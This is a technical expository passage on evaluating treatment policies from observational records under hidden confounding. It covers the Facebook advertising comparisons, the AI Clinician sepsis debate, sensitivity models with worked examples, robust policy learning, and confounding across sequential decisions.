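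*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) compared observational methods with 15 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook, which together covered about 500 million user records. In each experiment, Facebook had withheld the advertisement from a random control group. The researchers set that group aside and estimated the effect by comparing the remaining users who had seen the advertisement with those who had not. They tried propensity score matching, stratification, regression adjustment, and a doubly robust combination of regression and inverse propensity weighting. None reliably recovered the experimental result. The errors varied in size and direction, so an advertiser could not correct them by simply lowering the estimate.

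Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* (2023) with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded features per user, far more than an outside advertiser would have. They used propensity score matching within strata and double machine learning, which fits flexible models of both the exposure and the outcome and combines them so that small errors in either have little effect. The lift is the percentage by which the advertisement raises the rate of an outcome. The median lifts were as follows.

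| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Judging by the medians, the better method is off by a factor of about three for early outcomes and nearly five for late ones. It removed much of the bias that matching had left, so the choice of method matters. But even with 5,000 features and modern machine learning, the error was still several times larger than the effect. The late outcomes are the closest to revenue, and the true effect on them is small, so a modest difference between the people who saw the advertisement and those who did not can easily outweigh it.

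The design problem that complicated the hormone example is much less of a concern in the Facebook studies, because the experiments fix when exposure begins and both estimates come from the same campaign. The Facebook results are therefore stronger evidence about confounding itself, though weaker evidence about doctors' decisions. Facebook's software selects who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, and exposure also depends on users' own online activity. Doctors select patients on different grounds, and possibly less efficiently.

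### The AI Clinician

Nobody has run the trial for most medical archives. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a system for choosing sepsis treatments that Komorowski and co-authors published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Doctors treat septic shock with intravenous fluids and vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the condition kills more than 40 percent of patients in hospital and that the balance between the two treatments is still under debate.

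The system learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from Boston hospitals. The researchers used the same four-hour blocks and 25 dose combinations as Gottesman and colleagues, and sorted every block into one of 750 states by the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. The researchers estimated how often each action led from one state to another, then computed the value of every action with the kind of recursion given earlier for $Q^\pi$. In each state, the learned policy takes the action with the highest value.

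They evaluated this policy with self-normalised importance weights, the sequential form of the weighted average from the five-patient example, and tested it on a second database from many American hospitals. The 2018 paper reported a higher estimated value for the learned policy than for the doctors' own decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. Some readers drew much stronger conclusions from these results. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* concludes that such dosing exceeds "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes.

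The low mortality among matching patients only weakly supports any such conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes an earlier sepsis model for which researchers had made the same argument, but Gottesman and colleagues obtained much the same curve from random doses. The estimated policy value deserves more attention and led to a sharp exchange.

### What the critics said, and the reply

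In a 2019 paper, Jeter and co-authors criticized the system and questioned whether it learns optimal treatment at all. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in detail in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

Jeter and co-authors found that a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually scored better than the doctors' decisions under the same kind of estimator, which suggested to them that the estimator was unsound. Komorowski and colleagues accepted the finding but explained that scoring a no-drug policy means discarding every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They denied that the AI Clinician's score had benefited in the same way. If a bias towards healthy untreated patients had dominated, they argued, the system would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommends higher vasopressor doses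 and less fluid than doctors give.

This reply counters the claim that one particular bias explains everything, but it does not show that the estimate is right. A bias can shift the values of many doses without making zero the best dose. The explanation of the no-drug score also implies that untreated patients can be healthier in ways that the weights do not correct.

Unrecorded severity also came up in an argument over a single patient. Jeter and co-authors had published the course of a patient whose blood pressure stayed at 50, well below the usual target of 65, for more than ten hours while the doctors barely increased the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues called this a very unusual decision and wrote that "external factors most probably explain this peculiar profile". They may well be right, and any such factor that also affects survival is an unobserved confounder. An analyst will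 notice it only in cases as odd as this one, because when a doctor gives a little more of the drug to a patient who looks grey, the recorded dose looks normal.

To show how well their model fitted, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays from it, with treatments chosen according to the doctors' own policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47 percent, against 22.5 percent in the data, and the average stay was 14.5 blocks long, against 14.4. The agreement is close, but the simulation tests the model only on the policy that produced the data. In the album example, too, a model fitted to the log would predict the existing average exactly and still badly overrate recommending jazz to everyone.

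The estimate can also rest on very few patients. Komorowski and colleagues restricted the system to actions that doctors took relatively often, and reported that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action. They presented this as evidence that the system avoids rare decisions, but 5 percent is a low threshold, since a doctor picking at random among 25 combinations would choose any given one 4 percent of the time. In the other 237 states, at most 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action. Doctors' decisions also have to match the system's recommendations throughout a patient's stay, which left Gottesman and colleagues with very few usable patients.

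The critics' attempt to reproduce the system was also flawed. It used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. As Komorowski and colleagues pointed out, this leaves out the decision whether to start a drug at all, which is among the hardest in intensive care. Neither side could settle the dispute from the records. Komorowski and colleagues described their work as a proof of concept, said it was nowhere near ready for use on patients, and called for prospective testing first.

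### Treatment withdrawn from the dying

In intensive care, doctors sometimes reduce treatment because they and the family have agreed to stop trying to prolong the patient's life. The nurses turn down the vasopressor and keep the patient comfortable, and she dies within hours or days. If the data set includes the doses but not the decision, her last blocks look like those of a patient whose doctors judged that she no longer needed the drug.

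*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* lists this among the dangers of learning from hospital records, because a policy learned without adequate adjustment may unsafely recommend the same withdrawal. The same records can also bias a learner in the opposite direction, as a small invented example shows.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients in the same recorded state, doctors have moved 20 to comfort care. These 20 receive no vasopressor, and all die. The doctors are still trying to save the other 80, and they give the drug to half of them. Of the 40 patients in each half, 24 survive, so the drug has no effect. But in the records as a whole, 60 percent of treated patients survive (24 of 40), compared with 40 percent of untreated patients (24 of 60). An algorithm that maximises survival will therefore overestimate the drug's benefit by 20 percentage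 points and recommend it too often.

A different algorithm might stay close to what doctors usually do. In this state, doctors gave no drug to 60 of the 100 patients, although they were evenly split over the 80 they were trying to save. The algorithm would therefore recommend withholding the drug from everyone, including those 80. Restricting a system to common actions guards against unsupported recommendations, but here some of the common actions were taken for patients whose care had a different aim.

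The first of these errors works in the opposite direction from the usual one in sepsis data, where the drugs look worse than they are because sicker patients receive higher doses. Both can occur in the same records, and their balance may differ from one state to the next, so the AI Clinician's preference for more vasopressors is hard to interpret. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, on a later sepsis model, reports that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85 percent of the time and gave no treatment about 25 percent of the time, while every learned policy chose no treatment less often. Doctors may start vasopressors too late, but a policy learned from data that doesn't distinguish comfort care from ordinary treatment could also favor treating more.

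An analyst who knows when the comfort-care decision was made can end each stay at that point or add the decision to the state. This accounts for the formal order, but doctors may have begun limiting treatment some hours before anyone recorded it.

### Tests since then

Some later work with the AI Clinician has shown its recommendations to doctors. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an interactive tool that displays them beside a patient's history, and examines whether clinicians accept them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to measure how much the suggested doses change what doctors prescribe. These experiments matter for deployment, since a recommendation can't help if doctors ignore it. But they cannot supply the missing benchmark, because no patient receives the recommended treatment,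 so nobody learns whether it would have worked better.

Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, point out that the MIMIC-III sepsis records may also misstate which treatment a patient received. Staff may chart a dose late, make a coding mistake, or record an order that nobody carried out, and these errors may be more common when a patient is very ill. This breaks consistency, so it would bias the estimate even if the file contained everything the doctor knew. Their estimator treats the true action as hidden and infers it partly from the patient's next state, since a drug the patient received should affect that state. The method assumes, among other things, that the recorded action is a better guide to the true action than a guess, and that recording errors have no separate link with the outcome. It also assumes that the state contains everything that influenced both the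 true treatment and its outcome, so confounding by factors missing from the state would remain after the correction.

### Why one error does not correct another

A comparison with a trial does not yield a correction factor that an analyst with no trial could use to scale an estimate from other records.

In the hormone data, a correction factor taken from heart disease would have left most of the error for stroke in place and made the error for breast cancer worse, even though the women were in the same programme and took the same pill. After the researchers adjusted for confounders and time since starting the pill, the observational hazard ratio was still much further below the trial's for stroke than for heart disease. For breast cancer, the observational hazard ratio was somewhat higher than the trial's until the researchers also allowed for how soon after menopause each woman had started.

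Trials and observational studies have not converged with time either. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* pooled 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. Users had 70 percent more blood clots in the trials and 32 percent more in the observational studies. The observational studies still showed 21 percent fewer heart attacks among users, and the trials showed 14 percent more strokes. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, so the treatment may have affected them differently. A correction factor would wrongly remove any differences that arose this way.

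A comparison with a trial measures the combined error of one method, on one set of records, for one outcome, at the time when people made those decisions. That is enough to reject a claim that the recorded variables were sufficient in that case. It also gives an analyst some idea of how large an error to allow for in similar records, but judging which records are similar requires knowing how people made the decisions. Measuring the error for the sepsis archives would require a trial that would also make the estimate unnecessary.

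## What can be concluded about one decision when the confounder was never recorded?

Without a trial, an analyst can still work out the range of policy values compatible with the records. This is called partial identification. The width of the range depends on what the analyst assumes about the people who made the decisions.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded context. Doctors gave a drug to 500 of them, and 300 recovered. They withheld it from the other 500, and 250 recovered. The observed recovery rates are 0.6 with the drug and 0.5 without it, and the nominal propensity of each action is 0.5.

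The weakest useful assumption is that the outcome has known limits, here 0 and 1. If everyone had received the drug, the 300 recoveries among treated patients would still have happened. Between none and all of the 500 untreated patients would have recovered too, so the value of treating everyone lies between 0.30 and 0.80. By the same reasoning, the value of treating no one lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

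These ranges always overlap for two actions in the same context. The logged data cannot rule out the possibility that no untreated patient would have recovered with the drug and every treated patient would have recovered without it. In that case, everyone who recovers with the drug would also have recovered without it, so the drug cannot be better. Kallus and Zhou call policies based on such bounds highly conservative. Ranking the two actions requires some limit on how strongly the hidden information influenced the doctors.

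### Two ways to limit the hidden influence

The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares the odds given everything the decision maker used with the odds given the file alone:

$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\mu(a\mid x,u)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a\mid x,u)\big)}{\mu(a\mid x)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a\mid x)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

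The number $\Gamma$ is the sensitivity parameter. At $\Gamma=1$ there is no confounding, and with no limit on $\Gamma$ the analyst gets Manski's bounds again. In the drug example the nominal odds are 1, so $\Gamma=2$ allows true odds between 1/2 and 2, which means true propensities between 1/3 and 2/3.

Paul Rosenbaum's older model instead compares two people with the same file but different values of the confounder, and limits the ratio of their odds to $\Gamma$. Under the marginal model with $\Gamma=2$, one patient may have odds of 2 and another with the same file odds of 1/2. Their ratio is 4, which exceeds Rosenbaum's limit at the same $\Gamma$. The nominal propensity is an average of the true ones, so any situation that satisfies Rosenbaum's limit also satisfies the marginal one at the same $\Gamma$, but not the reverse. In the album example, covering what the logger knew about taste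 requires a $\Gamma$ of about 12.4 in the marginal model and 81 in Rosenbaum's.

### From the limit to a range

Applied to the outcomes, the earlier formula for the mix of hidden types gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]=\mathbb{E}\big[w\,r\mid x,a\big],\qquad w=\frac{\mu(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x,u)} .$$

The analyst knows only two things about the weights $w$. The sensitivity model bounds each weight between $\mu+(1-\mu)/\Gamma$ and $\mu+(1-\mu)\Gamma$, where $\mu$ is the nominal propensity. The weights must also average 1 among the people who received the action, because the hidden types together make up the whole group.

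To find the lowest possible value, the analyst gives the worst outcomes the highest weight and the rest the lowest. The condition on the average fixes the share of outcomes that get the high weight at $1/(1+\Gamma)$, whatever the propensity.

With a propensity of 0.5 and $\Gamma=2$, the weights lie between 0.75 and 1.5. For the lower bound, 167 of the 200 failures (a third of the 500 treated outcomes) get a weight of 1.5, and the other 33 failures and all 300 recoveries get 0.75. The recoveries then count as 225, so the lower bound is 225/500 = 0.45. Giving the weight of 1.5 to 167 recoveries instead produces an upper bound of 0.70.

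| Γ | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.375 to 0.625 | −0.175 to 0.325 |
| No limit | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.45 to 0.55 |

The ranges first touch at $\Gamma=1.25$, and beyond that the records no longer show which action is better. The lower bound of 0.45 is the value of treating everyone if only 30 percent of the untreated patients would have recovered with the drug, half the rate among the treated.

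Bounds like these are sharp, meaning no narrower range is valid under the same assumptions. Earlier methods often gave wider bounds because they let every weight go to its limit and then divided by the sum of the weights. In the drug example, that gives all 200 failures a weight of 1.5 and yields 225/525, or 0.43. But those weights average 1.05, so no set of true propensities could have produced them. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) modified a popular method of this kind to make its bounds sharp under Tan's model.

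### A policy that has to beat the baseline

Choosing between actions requires more than a range for each one. Kallus and Zhou start from a baseline policy $\pi_0$, usually the current standard of care, and look for a policy that improves on it under any hidden confounding allowed by the chosen $\Gamma$.

The analyst first estimates the nominal propensities, then sets limits on each record's inverse propensity weight. These limits define the uncertainty set, $\mathcal W_\Gamma$. In the drug example the nominal weight is 2, and at $\Gamma=2$ the true weight may be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

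For any candidate policy, the analyst then finds the weights in this set that make it compare worst with the baseline. The candidate's shortfall under those weights is its regret, and a negative regret is an improvement. These weights are easy to find, even though every record has its own. The analyst sorts the records by how much each would count against the candidate, gives those below a cut-off their lowest allowed weights and those above it their highest, and searches for the cut-off that gives the largest regret.

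The outer step chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{W\in\mathcal W_\Gamma}\big[\hat V(\pi_0;W)-\hat V(\pi;W)\big].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, such as short decision trees, and $\hat V(\pi;W)$ is the weighted estimate of a policy's value. The algorithm slightly adjusts the policy, finds the new worst weights and repeats.

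The guarantee follows from including the baseline in $\Pi$. The baseline's regret against itself is zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case regret is at most zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the true regret exceeds the worst-case regret by no more than a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. If the worst-case regret is clearly negative, the analyst can expect the policy to improve on the baseline, though by an unknown amount. The proof requires bounded outcomes, true propensities that stay away from zero, and a $\Gamma$ large enough to cover the actual confounding.

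### The hormone records again

Kallus and Zhou tried the method on the Women's Health Initiative data. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and scored the policies on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure minus an invented bonus for each treated woman to represent relief from symptoms, so lower was better. The baseline was to treat no one.

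With a bonus of 0.93 points, two methods that assume unconfoundedness did worse than the baseline. The robust policies also did worse, by as much as 0.25 points, when $\Gamma$ was below about 1.13. They did better, by up to 0.47 points, when $\Gamma$ was between about 1.15 and 1.25, and moved back towards treating no one at larger values. In the middle range of bonuses, they tended to select younger women.

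The robust method was less successful when the bonus was large enough to make hormones worthwhile for most women. It treated too few of them and gave up benefits, while ordinary inverse propensity scoring did well. With a bonus of 1.43 and $\Gamma$ near 1.28, the robust policy scored 0.51 points worse than treating no one, a result the guarantee is supposed to make unlikely.

The confounding may have exceeded that $\Gamma$, but chance explains the results at least as well. If the blood pressure readings were around 130 and nobody centred them first, the score of a policy that treats one woman in ten has a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is larger than any of these gains or losses, so the trial scores are weak evidence for or against the method.

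### Better estimates and two different goals

In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) replaced the search for the worst weights with a formula. For each context and action, the sharp bound depends only on the nominal propensity, one quantile of the outcome, and the average outcomes above and below that quantile. They estimate these from the log, then subtract an estimate of the error this introduces. The resulting estimator is efficient, meaning that with enough data no comparable estimator has a lower variance. It also handles more than two treatments.

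The simulations used a known strength of confounding, and both robust methods were given the correct $\Gamma$. The table shows the average improvement over random treatment across ten runs.

| True Γ | Ordinary IPS | Doubly robust | Minimax regret (Kallus and Zhou's method) | Sharp formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
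| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The new method clearly helps when confounding is strong, but the ordinary estimators performed better at $\Gamma=2$. Protecting against mild confounding can therefore hurt performance more than the confounding itself does.

They also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomised patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create confounding, they deleted 60 percent of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60 percent of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the file. The new method produced the best policy, measured by time to death, with $\Gamma$ set to 24. If the four groups were about equal and half the patients had above-average pressure, the deletions correspond to a $\Gamma$ of about 2. The best-performing $\Gamma$ is therefore not a reliable estimate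 of how much confounding there is.

Hess and colleagues describe maximising a policy's worst-case value as equivalent to maximising its worst-case improvement over a baseline. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, say that the two goals can differ, as they do in the drug example. At $\Gamma=2$, the worst-case value is 0.45 for treating everyone and 0.375 for treating no one, so an analyst maximising worst-case value would choose the drug. But the drug's effect could be as low as −0.175, so an analyst maximising worst-case improvement over no treatment would not switch to the drug. The goals appear equivalent to Hess and colleagues because their regret bound compares the candidate's worst-case value with the baseline's best-case value, even where both policies choose the same action. Under that bound, the no-treatment baseline could have a regret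 of 0.25 relative to itself.

Jin and colleagues derive a rule for each goal. To maximise the worst-case improvement over a baseline of no treatment, the policy treats a person only if the whole range for the effect is above zero. To maximise the worst-case value, it picks the action with the higher lower bound. The second rule favours the action doctors chose most often, since a higher propensity narrows an action's range. If both actions had an observed recovery rate of 0.5 but doctors chose one of them 80 percent of the time, the lower bounds at $\Gamma=2$ would be 0.45 for the common action and 0.30 for the rare one.

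In Jin and colleagues' simulation, the true $\Gamma$ was about 4.5. A policy that assumed no confounding treated 95 percent of people. The improvement rule did best with $\Gamma$ set to about 2.7, and it beat the value rule except when $\Gamma$ was set above its true value. As $\Gamma$ rose, Kallus and Zhou's method reduced the share of people treated much more sharply, which Jin and colleagues attribute to its looser bound.

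They also applied their methods to two real programmes. In a study of job training for disadvantaged adults, a policy based on the assumption of no confounding would train nearly everyone, while the robust policies selected people with more education and lower past earnings. For Head Start, an American preschool programme, the ordinary policy enrolled no children and the robust one prioritised children from poorer families with less educated mothers.

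The Head Start result presumably comes from the value rule, because widening the ranges can only shrink the group whose effect is certainly positive. If so, the result means only that these children's worst possible outcome looks less bad with the programme than without it, which is not evidence that the programme helps them.

### Where Γ comes from

Every result so far depends on $\Gamma$, which cannot be determined from the log, for the same reason that confounding cannot be detected from it.

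In the drug example, $\Gamma=1.25$ allows true propensities between 0.44 and 0.56. An analyst can ask the doctors who made the decisions whether anything they notice at the bedside could move their chance of giving the drug from 50 to 56 percent. Most doctors would probably say yes, so the drug's apparent advantage of 10 percentage points is fragile.

Another approach uses the recorded variables to judge how strong a hidden confounder might be. The analyst removes one variable at a time, estimates the propensities again and notes how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables multiplied the odds by between 0.8 and 1.2, although age and a few others had larger effects. Kallus and Zhou therefore suggest guarding against a $\Gamma$ of up to about 1.2 if no hidden factor is as informative as age. They also plot the worst-case performance of a policy trained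 at one value of $\Gamma$ when the true value differs. A policy trained at 1.05 could do substantial harm if the true value were between 1.1 and 1.2, while one trained at 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 with little loss in performance.

This comparison assumes that the hidden factor resembles the recorded ones, which is doubtful when the decision maker can see the patient. In the album example, taste was the main reason for the choice, and accounting for it would have required a $\Gamma$ above 12. No finite $\Gamma$ covers the patients in comfort care, because their true odds of receiving the vasopressor were zero. $\Gamma$ also bounds only confounding. Much of the error in the hormone studies came from when follow-up began, which a larger $\Gamma$ is not designed to correct.

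The job-training study that Jin and colleagues analyzed had assigned eligibility at random, although about 23 percent of the 9,223 applicants did not follow their assignment. Random eligibility gives a separate range for the effect of training. Jin and colleagues used this range as an external reference and chose the smallest $\Gamma$ whose lower bounds were at least as cautious for 80 percent of people. That $\Gamma$ was 2.5 for the improvement rule and 4.5 for the value rule. The hidden confounding was the same in both cases, so the two numbers measure how cautious the bounds are, not how strong the confounding was.

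Reporting the value at which the conclusion fails, here 1.25, is often more informative than choosing one value and presenting the resulting policy. Readers who know the hospital can then judge whether confounding of that size is likely.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The sensitivity model limits how strongly the hidden factor can affect the action, but not how strongly it can affect the outcome. The worst case is therefore a factor that, for every patient, separates recoveries from failures as well as the limit allows. Few real confounders are that informative. A method that plans for one may keep an inferior standard of care, which also harms patients. This happened in the hormone results with a large bonus and in the simulations at $\Gamma=2$.

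Sharp bounds remove the part of the excess caution that comes from impossible weights. Kallus and Zhou also offer a version that limits the average distance between the true and nominal weights, for cases in which hidden information affected only some patients. This gives a less cautious policy, but the analyst has to choose a second number.

Once the range of each action's possible value is known, the decision rule determines how cautious the choice is. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares several such rules. An optimist picks the action with the highest upper bound, and a pessimist picks the one with the highest lower bound. A third rule minimises the largest possible loss relative to the best action, whereas Kallus and Zhou measure regret relative to a baseline. A fourth, which Cui associates with healthcare, is to depart from the default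 only if the effect is certain to be positive.

At $\Gamma=2$, the first three rules choose the drug and the fourth withholds it. The first three choose it because its upper and lower bounds are both higher than those for withholding it, and because the largest possible loss from wrongly giving it is 0.175, compared with 0.325 from wrongly withholding it. These three rules do not always agree. In data on American men's education and earnings, Cui found a case in which the optimist's rule recommended study beyond high school and the other two recommended against it.

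The fourth rule can be defended on the grounds that a new treatment may do harm that the standard of care does not, so a hospital may reasonably want strong evidence before taking that risk. This argument is persuasive if the standard of care is known to be tolerable. It is much less persuasive in septic shock, where many patients die under existing care and there is no particular reason to consider that care the safe choice.

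## What changes when decisions follow one another?

A patient in septic shock needs a new decision every few hours. The ranges for a single decision do not apply to such a sequence, because a hidden influence that barely changes the estimate when it affects one decision can dominate the estimate when it affects every decision in a record.

### A hidden coin

Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which the treatment has no effect. For each patient, an unlogged coin toss decides the final outcome, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A doctor then decides $T$ times whether to act. Each time, she acts with probability $\sqrt\Gamma/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)$ if the coin shows heads and $1/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)$ if it shows tails. With $\Gamma=1.5$, these probabilities are 55 and 45 percent, and the odds of acting differ by a factor of 1.5, the most that Rosenbaum's model allows for this $\Gamma$.

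To evaluate "always act", an estimator can use only the records in which the doctor acted every time. These records all have the same nominal weight, so the estimate is their average outcome. The coin changes how often such a record occurs:

$$\frac{P(\text{acts every time}\mid\text{heads})}{P(\text{acts every time}\mid\text{tails})}=\frac{\big(\sqrt\Gamma/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)\big)^T}{\big(1/(1+\sqrt\Gamma)\big)^T}=\Gamma^{T/2}.$$

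Heads and tails are equally common, so these records contain $\Gamma^{T/2}$ successes for every failure, and the estimated value is $\Gamma^{T/2}/(1+\Gamma^{T/2})$. At $\Gamma=1.5$, it grows with $T$ as follows.

| Decisions | Successes per failure | "Always act" | "Never act" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 7.59 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
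| 20 | 57.7 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Both policies have a value of 0.5. In 100,000 records of ten decisions each, the doctor acts at every decision in about 145, and in 128 of those the patient's coin landed heads.

The ratio of successes to failures grows exponentially, but the error itself cannot exceed 0.5 here because the outcome lies between 0 and 1. This limit is little comfort, since most doctors would consider a shift from 45 to 55 percent too small to mention.

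The same log could have come from a hospital with no confounding, where always acting achieves 0.88. Any valid worst-case range for ten decisions at $\Gamma=1.5$ must therefore include both 0.5 and 0.88, so it does not settle the comparison.

### When only one decision has a hidden reason

Analysts have a better chance of getting a useful estimate if they know that hidden information affected only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues suggest two settings in which this is plausible. A senior doctor may make a first judgement at the bedside, and the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. Or a bank employee may screen a new client for fraud, and all later decisions use logged data.

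Their simplest bound is the ordinary weighted estimate with every positive return divided by $\Gamma$. In the earlier drug example, where half the patients received the drug and 60 percent of those recovered, this gives a lower bound of 0.30 at $\Gamma=2$. The lower bound is also 0.30 with no limit on confounding, so assuming $\Gamma=2$ does not tighten it.

A better bound leaves the observed outcomes unchanged and considers only how the patients who did not receive the action would have fared with it. Let $L(w)$ be the frequency of a set of potential outcomes $w$ among these patients, divided by its frequency among the patients who received the action. This likelihood ratio is unobservable, but Rosenbaum's limit implies that its values for any two sets of outcomes differ by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. Its average among the patients who received the action must also be 1.

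In the drug example, the worst case at $\Gamma=2$ counts each of the 200 failures twice as heavily as each of the 300 recoveries. The untreated patients would then have recovered at a rate of 300/(300 + 400), or 0.43, with the drug. Treating everyone is worth at least 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.51. (The marginal model gave 0.45 at the same $\Gamma$ because it allows more confounding.)

With continuous measurements and many possible histories, an analyst cannot search through every likelihood ratio. Namkoong and colleagues use convex duality, which replaces a search for worst-case weights with an equivalent or slightly more cautious problem that is easier to solve. Here that problem is ordinary prediction with a lopsided penalty:

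$$\kappa(h,a)=\arg\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\Gamma(z-f)\,\big|\,h,a\big],\qquad \ell_\Gamma(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & e\ge 0\\ \tfrac12\Gamma e^2 & e<0.\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the recorded history up to the confounded decision, $a$ is the action taken there, and $z$ is the patient's total reward multiplied by the importance weights of all later decisions. The loss weights overpredictions $\Gamma$ times as heavily as underpredictions, which lowers the prediction. In the drug example, the best prediction satisfies 0.6(1 − f) = 2 × 0.4f, so f is 0.43 again.

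The final bound combines observed outcomes for patients who received the action with $\kappa$ for the rest, and weights earlier decisions in the usual way. It requires only one prediction model for each possible action at the confounded step. The bound is tight when that step is the last one, but looser when it comes earlier, because the penalty then also counts chance variation in the later weights as possible confounding.

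### Antibiotics and speech devices

Namkoong and colleagues tested the bound on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and 8 actions, one for each combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Each simulated stay lasted at most five steps, with a reward of 1 for discharge or −1 for death. Two policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and giving them was truly better. A hidden variable linked to a better course of illness also made early antibiotics more likely, so the ordinary estimate exaggerated their benefit.

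When the true $\Gamma$ was 5, the new bounds ranked the antibiotics policy first until the assumed $\Gamma$ reached 5.6. The simple bounds stopped distinguishing the policies at an assumed $\Gamma$ of 1.75.

The second simulation modelled children with autism who speak very little. They were randomly assigned to start with either a therapist's language programme or a speech-generating device. After 12 weeks, clinicians could add the device for children in the language programme, and they favoured those they expected to benefit. In one version, starting with the programme and adding the device for slow responders was worse than using the device throughout. With a true $\Gamma$ of only 2, the ordinary estimate ranked the worse strategy higher, but the new lower bound correctly showed that confounding could account for all of its apparent advantage.

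In another version, the adaptive policy really was better. An earlier, longer paper by Namkoong and colleagues reports that, with confounded data, the new bound confirmed this up to an assumed $\Gamma$ of 4.2. Without confounding, the new bound confirmed the advantage up to 2.78 and the simple bound up to 1.32. If the treatment effects were the same in both runs, as they appear to have been, adding confounding made the conclusion look more robust. This can happen because confounding exaggerated the apparent benefit, and a larger benefit takes more assumed confounding to explain away. A high threshold is therefore reassuring only if the analyst has separate grounds for thinking the actual confounding is weaker than that threshold.

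The assumption that only one decision is confounded is also optimistic for real sepsis records. Undiagnosed heart failure may delay the first antibiotics, and on the second day a doctor who has begun to suspect it may give less fluid. Namkoong and colleagues present their test as a necessary one, because a conclusion that fails when one decision is confounded will also fail when several are. A conclusion that passes could still fail with several confounded decisions. Extending the method to even a few confounded decisions means optimising over products of likelihood ratios, and their convex methods do not apply to that problem.

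### How long a hidden reason lasts

In the coin example, one toss influences all ten decisions. Suppose instead that the coin is tossed afresh at each step, and the final outcome is the share of tosses that are heads. The doctor is still more likely to act after heads, to the same degree as before. "Always act" is still worth 0.5 but now appears to be worth 0.55, whether there are two decisions or twenty.

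Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) organise the problem around this difference in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*. A fresh, or memoryless, confounder may depend on the current recorded state but not on anything earlier. Their examples are an accident during treatment and a supply shock that changes the price of oil. A persistent confounder, such as an unrecorded genetic condition, stays the same throughout a record. The table lists these cases and two others.

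| Hidden influence | Setting that might fit | What the log allows |
|---|---|---|
| On one known decision | Expert's first judgement, then a protocol | A range, given Γ |
| Fresh at each step | Accidents during treatment, supply shocks | A range, given Γ, that usually widens with more decisions |
| Fixed for each person | Genetic condition | Sometimes a single value, if records are long |
| Fixed for each person, plus effects of time shared by all | Customers' education, together with public holidays | Sometimes a single value, with many people and many steps |
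| Varies freely by person and time | A doctor's changing impression of a patient | Nothing reliable without further variables or assumptions |

For fresh confounders, Kausik and colleagues construct two processes that produce identical logs but give the same policy different values. If $\Gamma=1+\varepsilon$ and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the difference can be proportional to $\varepsilon T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Even an infinite log therefore only narrows the policy's value to a range. They also prove that the error of several estimation methods is at most of order $\varepsilon T^2$, so a small $\varepsilon$ limits this error when the confounders are fresh.

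### Working backwards from the worst case

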